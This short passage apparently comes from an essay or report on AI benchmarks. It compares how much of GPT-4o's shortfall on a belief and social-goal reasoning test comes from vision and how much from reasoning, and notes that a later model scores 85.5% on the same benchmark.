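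Shi and colleagues' test of GPT-4o comes close to the first half of this comparison. GPT-4o scored 2.6 points lower when it had to see the events than when it was given the correct actions, and even with the correct actions it scored 40.3 points below people. By that measure, poor reasoning was a much larger problem than poor vision. But the figures average over beliefs and social goals, and they are for a 2024 model. GPT-5.4 scores 85.5% on the same benchmark, so much of the weakness in reasoning has gone, and visual errors may account for a larger share of the remaining mistakes.
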